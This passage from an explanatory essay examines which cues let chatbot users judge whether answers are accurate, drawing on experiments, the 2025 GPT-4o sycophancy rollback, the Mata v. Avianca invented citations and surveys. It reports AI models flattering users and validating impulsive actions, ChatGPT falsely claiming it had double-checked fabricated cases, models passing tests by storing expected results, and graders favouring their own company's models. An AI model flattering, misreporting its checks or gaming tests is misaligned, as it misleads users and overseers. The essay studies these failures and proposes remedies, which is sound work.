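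Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows how often a model's most common answer was right, both overall and when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The Claude results come from a small check with 48 questions.

| Model | Right overall | Right when samples agreed | Likelihood ratio |
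|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |

GPT-4.1 was highly consistent on 77% of the questions, including many it got wrong, so its consistency did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more accurate. If so, consistency could become less informative as developers continue this training.

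Changing the question can reveal more than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders on only 56% of the questions. A user can also ask about a claim and its opposite in separate chats. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which a user can notice without knowing the subject. But this check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

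### Asking a different model

Goldman's result about dependent sources applies to chatbots, because models make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison of 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

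Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time. When the first is right, the second is right 90% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and 60% of those shared errors are identical. The second then agrees with 90% of the first one's right answers and 36% of its wrong ones. When the two agree, a user's confidence in the answer should rise from 80% to 91%. If their errors were unrelated and wrong answers were spread evenly over three options, agreement would raise it to 98%.

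Disagreement is more informative in this example and should lower the user's confidence in the first answer from 80% to 38%. Asking a second chatbot may therefore be more useful for finding doubtful answers than for confirming good ones.

Checking answers against a second model can also expose some stable errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the stable errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which leaves out questions that one of the two models answered correctly. Both models are old, though, and newer ones may share more errors.

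Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers overall, which were right 72% of the time. Some of the errors may have been matters of judgment, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people chose.

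Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. Comparing the models' answers to those 17 problems couldn't have revealed the right ones, although any disagreement between the answers would at least have warned the user.

A second opinion from a person may be more independent than one from another chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice about grapefruit would probably learn more from a pharmacist than from another chatbot.

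Chatbots that search the web may be more independent of one another if they read different pages. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Users would have to check the sources to know whether two chatbots had relied on the same one.

### What a test score says about one question

A model's track record gives a user a starting level of confidence in its answers, but it doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An overall score can be a misleading starting point. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of 1,000 drug questions correctly, but gets 95% of the 800 questions about common drugs right and only 70% of the 200 about rare ones. Someone asking about a rare drug should start with 70% confidence in the answer, not 90%.

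Real systems can be just as uneven. Rao and colleagues found that 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open in answers about mathematics and 17% in answers about healthcare and medicine. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

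Users also need to know what a test counts as a failure. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists found a significant issue in 45% of more than 3,000 answers about the news, but they judged sourcing and context as well as accuracy. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard asks about false claims that are spreading online, so this figure doesn't show how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong.

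The form of the question also affects scores. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model in that test failed on 12.7% of them. People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so multiple-choice scores may overstate how well it will answer their questions. Grading errors can also distort scores. Chen's first grading program misjudged long-winded answers, which put the measured accuracy of one model off by 26 percentage points.

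A score can go out of date when a company updates its chatbot. Amani and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same 1,000 prompts. One model searched the web for 140 of them, another for 417 and the third for 634. A test of "ChatGPT" means little unless the testers say which version they used and whether it could search. Ding couldn't recover the exact versions behind most of the GPT-4.1 results, and had to repeat part of the experiment with the version recorded.

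Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that AI systems should have to demonstrate competence to earn trust. It matters who runs the demonstration, because a developer can choose which tests to publish, and the research on cancer drugs showed that funding can be strongly associated with favorable results. Outside evaluators have interests too. Broadcasters, for example, compete with chatbots for people's attention.

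The problem remains when an AI model does the grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right.

Track records also lose value if developers train models on the test questions or on very similar ones. New questions help prevent this, and NewsGuard uses claims currently in the news, which makes its test harder to prepare for. A novice still has to trust the testers, but this is easier when several groups with different interests get similar results.

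### Answers that a computer can check

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case in which a user can ignore how a model writes. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so passing it remains a reliable sign that a proof is valid even when developers train models to pass.

The user has to trust the checker, know what the proof assumes, and know whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the statement would be easy to prove, since any even number is 1 plus another odd number. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

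Comparing the formal statement with the original question takes some expertise, though usually much less than checking a long proof. The user also needs to see the checker's own result, because a chatbot can write "I have verified this proof" when it hasn't.

Code that passes tests is a weaker version of the same cue. Running a program can expose errors that other models would miss. When Chen judged programs this way, every model in the comparison failed the same 7.9% of tasks. But passing shows only that a program works on the cases in the tests. A program that converts doses from milligrams to milliliters might pass every test with whole numbers and fail on decimals. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. A model that can see the tests may also pass them without solving the problem, for example by storing the expected results.

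A program can check only part of an answer to most everyday questions. Al Kalbani and colleagues used one to confirm that quotations appeared in the articles, but people had to judge whether the models had interpreted them correctly. A program could confirm that a sentence about grapefruit appears on the academy's website, but not that it answers a particular patient's question.

The table judges these cues, and the surface cues, by the four conditions for a legitimate cue.

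| Cue | Does it go with accuracy? | Can a novice observe it? | Does it survive optimization? | Can a user learn that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, expert-sounding prose | Probably very little, since nearly all answers have it | Yes | No, raters can reward it in wrong answers too | No, and experience with people can mislead |
| Warm tone | Warmer versions of some models were less accurate | Yes | No, companies can adjust it at will | Only from published tests |
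| A voice or the word "I" | There is no reason to expect so | Yes | No | No |
| Length | Slightly in one test, not in another | Yes | No, raters may reward length itself | Only from published tests |
| Confident wording | Unclear | Yes | No | Only from published tests |
| Explanation or displayed reasoning | Little, though a contradiction is a warning | Yes | Doubtful, since wrong explanations can be consistent | Partly, since contradictions are clear errors |
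| Stated confidence, such as "90% sure" | Somewhat, depending on the model | Yes, by asking | Only if training penalizes overconfidence | Only from published tests |
| Answering instead of declining | Yes, in models that rarely guess | Yes | Only if training penalizes wrong answers | Only from published tests |
| Presence of a link | Weakly at best | Yes | No, links are easy to add | Partly, by opening links |
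| Source that supports the answer | Yes | Often, by reading it | Mostly, if the publisher is independent | Yes, for simple facts from trusted publishers |
| Same answer when asked again | Somewhat, depending on the model | Yes, with effort | Doubtful, since training can increase repetition | Only from published tests |
| Agreement between models | Yes, but less than independent agreement would | Yes, with effort | Doubtful, if models become more alike | Only from published tests |
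| Track record on similar questions | Yes, as a starting point | Yes, if testers publish it | Only with fresh or secret questions | Yes, if the user trusts the testers |
| Code that passes tests | Yes, for the cases in the tests | Yes, by running it | Only if the model can't exploit the tests | Yes, for tests the user understands |
| Proof that passes a checker | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes, from the checker's result | Yes, if the checker is sound | Yes, but someone must check what the statement means |

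## Chatbots in use: logs, incidents, court cases and surveys

In experiments, researchers choose the questions and usually decide how often the chatbot will be wrong. Outside the laboratory, people ask their own questions, and company logs, court files and survey responses record some of what they do with the answers. These records capture real behavior, but each leaves out many people, and none includes a controlled comparison of answers that have the same content but differ in manner.

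### What users type back

Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). ("Fluency" here means skill at using AI, not smooth prose.) A Claude model read each conversation and marked whether the user did any of 11 things, such as checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table shows how users' behavior in those conversations differed from their behavior in the rest.

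| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Kept refining the result | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. The figures fit that explanation but can't establish it, because users weren't randomly assigned to get an artifact and nobody rated how polished anything looked. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that people may test the result elsewhere, for example by running the code.

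Laziness is a less likely explanation. Users who kept refining the result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, perhaps partly because longer conversations give people more chances to do so. Artifact conversations involved more refining, so they would be expected to include more questioning, but they included less.

Anthropic's sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out someone who asks about grapefruit juice, reads the reply and closes the window. This gap matters more for novices. Logs also don't show whether a patient believed the reply or called a pharmacist to check it.

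Logs are better at recording what the chatbot does. The software developer Simon Willison quotes another Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, in which an automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Users can seldom find out that the chatbot was wrong to agree with them on those subjects. The classifier looked at things like whether Claude was willing to push back, so it measured Claude's behavior and not the quality of its advice.

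### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

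In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the rewards it used in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can mark down only the errors they notice. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company compares a frank version of a model with an agreeable one and scores each by subtracting thumbs-down from thumbs-up.

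| For every 100 answers | Frank version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 20 |
| Thumbs-up | 10 | 15 |
| Thumbs-down, if users notice one error in five | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 8 | 11 |
| Score if users noticed every error | 0 | −5 |

The agreeable version is wrong twice as often but still scores higher unless users notice more than half of the errors. Training on the clicks would therefore work tolerably well for topics where users notice most errors, such as train times, but badly for topics where they miss most of them, such as drug interactions.

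OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release. In such trials it looks at clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results were good. They were weaker evidence than they seemed, because users' approval had also helped to train the model, just as a follower's agreement adds little support for what Goldman's guru says. Expert testers provided more independent evidence, and some of them said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

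Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. OpenAI's account doesn't go that far, and it doesn't show whether he is right, because the company changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without that data. Still, the account describes events that outsiders could not have observed, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure of its own judgment.

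The incident shows that approval can push a model towards flattery, but not how many people believed something false as a result. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects" how people experience and trust it, but gives no measurement of that effect.

### Complaints about a colder model

Less than four months later, users complained about the opposite problem. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison read users' reactions on Reddit the next day and found that losing the old model was the biggest single complaint (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within a week.

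On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The company described this warmth as small acknowledgments such as "Good question". It distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

The distinction is sensible, but flattery doesn't always feel insincere, and Cheng's participants didn't seem to recognize it as flattery. "Good question" is close to the "Amazing question!" in Yazan's quiz, where friendliness seemed to make people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. A test that counts how often a model flatters people wouldn't measure that effect.

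OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner. *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a "warmer" model that November, after users said that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. In February 2026 the company made the next version more measured in tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March describe a model with fewer unnecessary caveats, followed by an update that reduced teasers like "You'll never believe…". The company said that the March model was also more accurate, so fewer caveats may have been justified. But a user who noticed ChatGPT sounding more confident that month couldn't have known whether this reflected better answers or a preference for fewer caveats.

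The number of people who want a warm chatbot is hard to estimate. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o for a subset of paying users because they needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people.

That figure probably understates the demand for warmth, because OpenAI had restored the old model only for paying users, who had to select it, and the newer models had become warmer in the meantime. The complaints may overstate that demand, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it. Liking a chatbot's manner is also different from trusting its answers. For example, one user quoted by Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it, which is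 not a judgment about its accuracy.

### Invented cases in court

People who believe a false answer from a chatbot usually leave no record of it. Courts are an exception, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every cited case and judges write down what went wrong. The best-known record is federal judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and the reply depended on federal bankruptcy law and an international treaty, which he knew little about. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue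 his side and then repeatedly asked for cases, and ChatGPT made up the ones it gave him.

Schwartz later said that the cases had signs of reliability, such as the names of judges from the right places and detailed facts. Castel agreed that they looked superficially like real decisions, but he called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese*, "gibberish". Even a reader without legal training could notice that the decision begins as a claim over a man's death, turns into a claim by a passenger who was denied boarding, and stops without a conclusion.

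Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, read it for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors, but did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz because they had worked together for more than 25 years. That experience was some evidence about the quality of Schwartz's usual research, but not about research done with a tool he had just started using.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. In the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the chatbot said it was. When he asked for its source, the chatbot apologized for any confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said the case was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases were real.

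The ruling is good evidence that ChatGPT assured Schwartz that invented cases were real, but much weaker evidence that its assurances persuaded anyone. Schwartz's first sworn statement suggested that the chatbot's confident answers had deceived him. In a later one, he said that he already strongly suspected *Varghese* was fake when he asked ChatGPT about it, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. He had also searched for the case himself and failed to find it. Castel concluded that Schwartz's shifting explanations undermined his credibility and supported a finding of bad faith.

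Schwartz's account of his earlier thinking may be more informative, though he had an obvious motive for giving it. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, he supposed that they might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. If that is true, he misunderstood what kind of source he was using, and less polished writing might not have corrected him.

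### How many such cases there are

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

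New cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth, though the latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light. He largely credits the slowdown to better models and tools. Lawyers don't seem to be abandoning AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

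Citations could also remain unsound even if invented cases became rarer. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't make, and that such mistakes look like ordinary legal writing. In the test on Colombian law, these mistakes were far more common than invented citations. An opposing lawyer can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real one to find out that it is irrelevant.

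We can't calculate an error rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Most involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, although more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The cases also provide little evidence about the effect of fluency. An invented citation in a filing shows that nobody checked it properly, but the reason could be a convincing style, a deadline or the cost of a legal database.

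### What people say, and what they do

Surveys include people who don't appear in court files or company samples, but they depend on what people are willing and able to report. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems but 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

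BBC research published that October found that just over a third of British adults trusted AI to produce accurate news summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. At the same time, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC released an audit of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions. They found significant issues in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% of all answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

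About four in five of the answers in the audit had no major accuracy problem. Someone who expected that rate could reasonably tell a pollster either "I trust it" or "I don't", because the poll question sets no standard for how accurate a source has to be. The audit therefore doesn't show whether people were right to trust these summaries. It is also more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced their models.

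Some of the gap between how much people say they distrust AI and how much they rely on it comes from the survey questions. A person asked about "AI systems" may think of surveillance or lost jobs, and can distrust those but still believe what a chatbot says about the boiling point of ethanol. Some people may also say they distrust AI because it sounds prudent.

Relying on a source one doesn't fully trust can be reasonable too. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking it takes ten minutes and always reveals a mistake, then checking is worthwhile only if an undetected mistake would be worse than losing 50 minutes, because a fifth of 50 is ten. By that measure, a question about simvastatin is worth checking, but most questions about films aren't. Neither survey shows whether people skip the check mainly when little is at stake.

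A more worrying possibility is that people doubt AI in general but don't apply that doubt to the clear, finished answer in front of them. The experiments give this some support. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed wrong advice that they could have checked, and people who reported knowing more about AI followed the flood-barrier assistant more readily, even though they rated it as less honest. Surveys and logs can't confirm that this happens in daily life, because the people surveyed are not the people in the logs. To find out, researchers would have to ask users how far they trust a chatbot and then track what those same users check, including by calling a pharmacist.

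## What developers can do, and what has been tried

Developers choose much of a chatbot's manner, so they share responsibility for what users conclude from it. They can change how answers look, how they train a model to write them, and what the model does when an answer is uncertain. Researchers have tested several such changes on people, and some made matters worse.

### When a cue exploits the user

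A cue such as an expert style, which a model can pick up in training, can mislead people without anyone intending it. The company's responsibility changes if it learns that the style makes people believe wrong answers and keeps it because they use the product more. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) describes digital interfaces that companies design to earn revenue by increasing engagement, viewing time and clicks. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may gain from a human-like manner while users and institutions bear the harm. A company would be deceiving people on purpose if it instructed its chatbot to claim it had checked sources when it hadn't.

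According to Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a system is deceptive if it can systematically give users false beliefs, even if it has no goals of its own. By this definition, all of these cases are deception. That makes sense for users, because a patient who takes bad advice is harmed just the same whatever the company intended. But intentions matter for blame, because a company that knew about the effect has put its own interests ahead of its users', while one that didn't know should have looked for it.

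In a 2024 prize essay, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani proposed two tests for when a false belief undermines someone's autonomy, meaning their ability to act according to their own values. Under the first, a belief undermines autonomy if it leads a person to do something other than what they intend, as when someone who wants to go to Oxford boards a train to Cambridge by mistake. Under the second, which comes from the law on medical consent, it undermines autonomy if a reasonable person in the same position would want to know the truth before deciding. Marchegiani returned to chatbots and autonomy in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*.

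Marchegiani's essay is about chatbots that people mistake for humans. It cites an experiment in which such chatbots sold as much as experienced workers, but sales fell by 80% when customers knew they were dealing with a machine. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude already know they are dealing with a machine, but they may mistakenly think that a reassuring tone reflects knowledge of the subject. If that tone persuades a patient to drink the grapefruit juice, they put their health at risk despite wanting to stay healthy. They would also want to know that the tone was no evidence. Both tests therefore count against the cue in this case.

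Some false beliefs do no such damage. In Marchegiani's example, a traveler to Oxford loses nothing by wrongly thinking that the train continues to Manchester. Similarly, someone who imagines that a chatbot enjoys helping loses little or nothing by it if they rely on the chatbot because of its test results.

An AI system can also lead a user to a true belief in the wrong way. Karnatak and colleagues contrast a user who accepts a correct answer after examining the evidence with one who accepts it because the interface encourages deference. The second user would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily.

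Developers can test whether a cue such as warmth exploits people by asking whether it would still affect them if they knew how well it indicated accuracy. A frightened patient may find a kind reply comforting even after learning that kindness is no sign of accuracy. But if the patient would then stop believing the reply's medical claim, the company was benefiting from a misunderstanding.

### What warmth is good for

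Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots. The benefits they found include emotional relief, greater openness to care, wider access to it, and support when people need it. A friendly chatbot may also help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. A patient who is too embarrassed to ask a pharmacist about mixing alcohol with a medicine might ask a chatbot, and a fairly reliable answer is better than a guess. Only six of the works reported empirical studies, so the case for these benefits relies more on argument than on measurement.

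Opinions differ on how far developers should go. Heersmink and colleagues mention the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that chatbots shouldn't use emojis. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues consider the effects of human-like AI often benign but warn that users may come to rely on it too much. The works Ferrario reviews don't support a general verdict either way.

The best compromise is for a chatbot to be warm towards the person without letting warmth stand in for evidence. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, warn that friendliness can make fallible information seem trustworthy. In the friendly reply about grapefruit, "What a sensible thing to check!" is a remark about the user, while "you'll be absolutely fine" is a medical claim. A better reply could keep the first and correct the second:

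> What a sensible thing to check! I'm afraid a gap of a few hours isn't enough, because grapefruit can affect simvastatin for up to three days. It's best to skip the juice until you've asked your pharmacist.

This rule may not be enough. In Yazan's quiz, people seemed more willing to agree with the friendly answers, even though both versions made the same claims. Developers can't tell from reading a reply whether its warmth changes how much people believe its claims, so they have to test it on people.

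### An audit, step by step

To test a warm manner, a company could start with several hundred of its chatbot's answers to real questions and ask specialists to mark each one right or wrong. Editors would then write a plain and a warm version of every answer, keeping the facts, figures and hedges the same. Novices would see a random mixture, never both versions of one answer, and rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. Here are some invented results:

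| Version | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Warm | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Change | +8 | +12 | −4 |

Warmth raised trust in right answers by 8 points and trust in wrong answers by 12, so people became worse at telling them apart. A company that looked only at average trust would think the warm version had succeeded.

The auditors should also record whether people act on the answers. Suppose the table showed the percentage of answers people acted on, and the chatbot was right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 plain answers, people would act on 560 right ones and 100 wrong ones. With warm answers, they would act on 624 right ones and 124 wrong ones. The warm version adds 64 good decisions and 24 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad decision is less than about 2.7 times the benefit of a good one. That may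 be true of film recommendations but probably isn't true of advice about medicines.

Next, the auditors need to check whether the chatbot stays as accurate when it writes warm answers itself, since training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. If it were right only 75% of the time in its warm setting, people would act on 585 right answers and 155 wrong ones. That is 25 more good decisions and 55 more bad ones than with the plain version.

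A small audit, of 100 people for example, can easily miss such effects, so finding no significant effect is little reassurance. For a four-point fall in discrimination to be twice its standard error, the company would need about 2,200 judgments in each of the four groups, assuming each judgment came from a different person.

Auditors should also measure people's general readiness to agree separately from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment on chatbot politeness that did this. In the example, warmth multiplied the odds of acting on an answer by about 1.5 for right answers and 1.6 for wrong ones, so most of the change was a greater readiness to agree, whether or not the answer was right.

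### Wording that expresses doubt

The simplest remedy is for a chatbot to say when it isn't sure. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some people worked without AI, while others saw answers from an invented AI system that got four of them right. In two groups, half of the system's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

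| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. A further analysis suggested that this was because people became less likely to accept wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either measure, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't significant either.

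The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. People in the first-person group did about equally well on questions with hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges therefore seem to have made them more careful in general.

Making people more cautious about every answer is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but it can be harmful when the AI is usually right. Suppose hedges make people reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 2% of right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, people avoid one error and lose almost two correct answers for every 100 it gives. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging lowered acceptance without making people more accurate. Hedges should do more good if a model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

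People also have to understand the hedge as the developer intended. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Readers responded very differently to "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a developer might treat as synonyms.

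Explaining why an AI is uncertain may have little effect on its users. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain, but explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Honest hedges could also lose a company customers. When the AI used first-person hedges, participants' willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant found it "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users will be tempted to remove such hedges, even if they help people get more answers right.

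### Less human-like phrasing

Ferrario and colleagues found proposals to reduce chatbots' human-like cues and measure the effects on trust, but these didn't specify which designs to compare or how. Cohn's experiments offer limited support for replacing "I" with "the system", which had no overall effect on how accurate people thought the answers were.

Removing every "I" to prevent anthropomorphism might also make a useful hedge less effective, for little gain. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedge that most clearly helped people was the one containing "I", and it didn't make the system seem more human-like. The system's average rating for human-likeness was 3.00 with that hedge and 3.07 without hedges.

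### Confidence labels and highlighted words

Developers can also add a sign of doubt beside a chatbot's answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Many participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

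People rated a chatbot's answers as slightly more accurate when they were labeled high confidence (an average of 3.77 out of 5) than when they were labeled low confidence (3.62). Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the arbitrary label affected people's judgments as much as correctness did. The researchers found no evidence that the label's effect differed between right and wrong answers. Once participants learned whether an answer was right, the label no longer affected their trust.

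Interviews with eight users also suggest that even a perfectly calibrated confidence percentage could mislead people, because they interpret it differently. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One said that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

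Developers can highlight a model's less certain words to try to show people exactly what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI had answered wrongly. People who saw the less certain words in red were no more accurate than people who saw no sign of uncertainty, and they agreed with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4%).

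The color showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model may split its probability between "begins" and "starts" but give a wrong dose a high probability. Readers may also have assumed that words without red were safe to trust, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Another group saw the answer as a diagram, with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They became less confident in their own answers, but they also made fewer web searches and were less likely to open a link (an estimated 32% chance, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty information). Reading the diagram may have felt like checking the answer. None of the three displays in the experiment made people significantly more accurate.

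Highlighting can also make people too skeptical. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Average agreement with the AI would not show this trade-off, so an audit has to examine right and wrong answers separately.

### Reminders to check

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But the same notice under every answer can't help users choose which answers to check.

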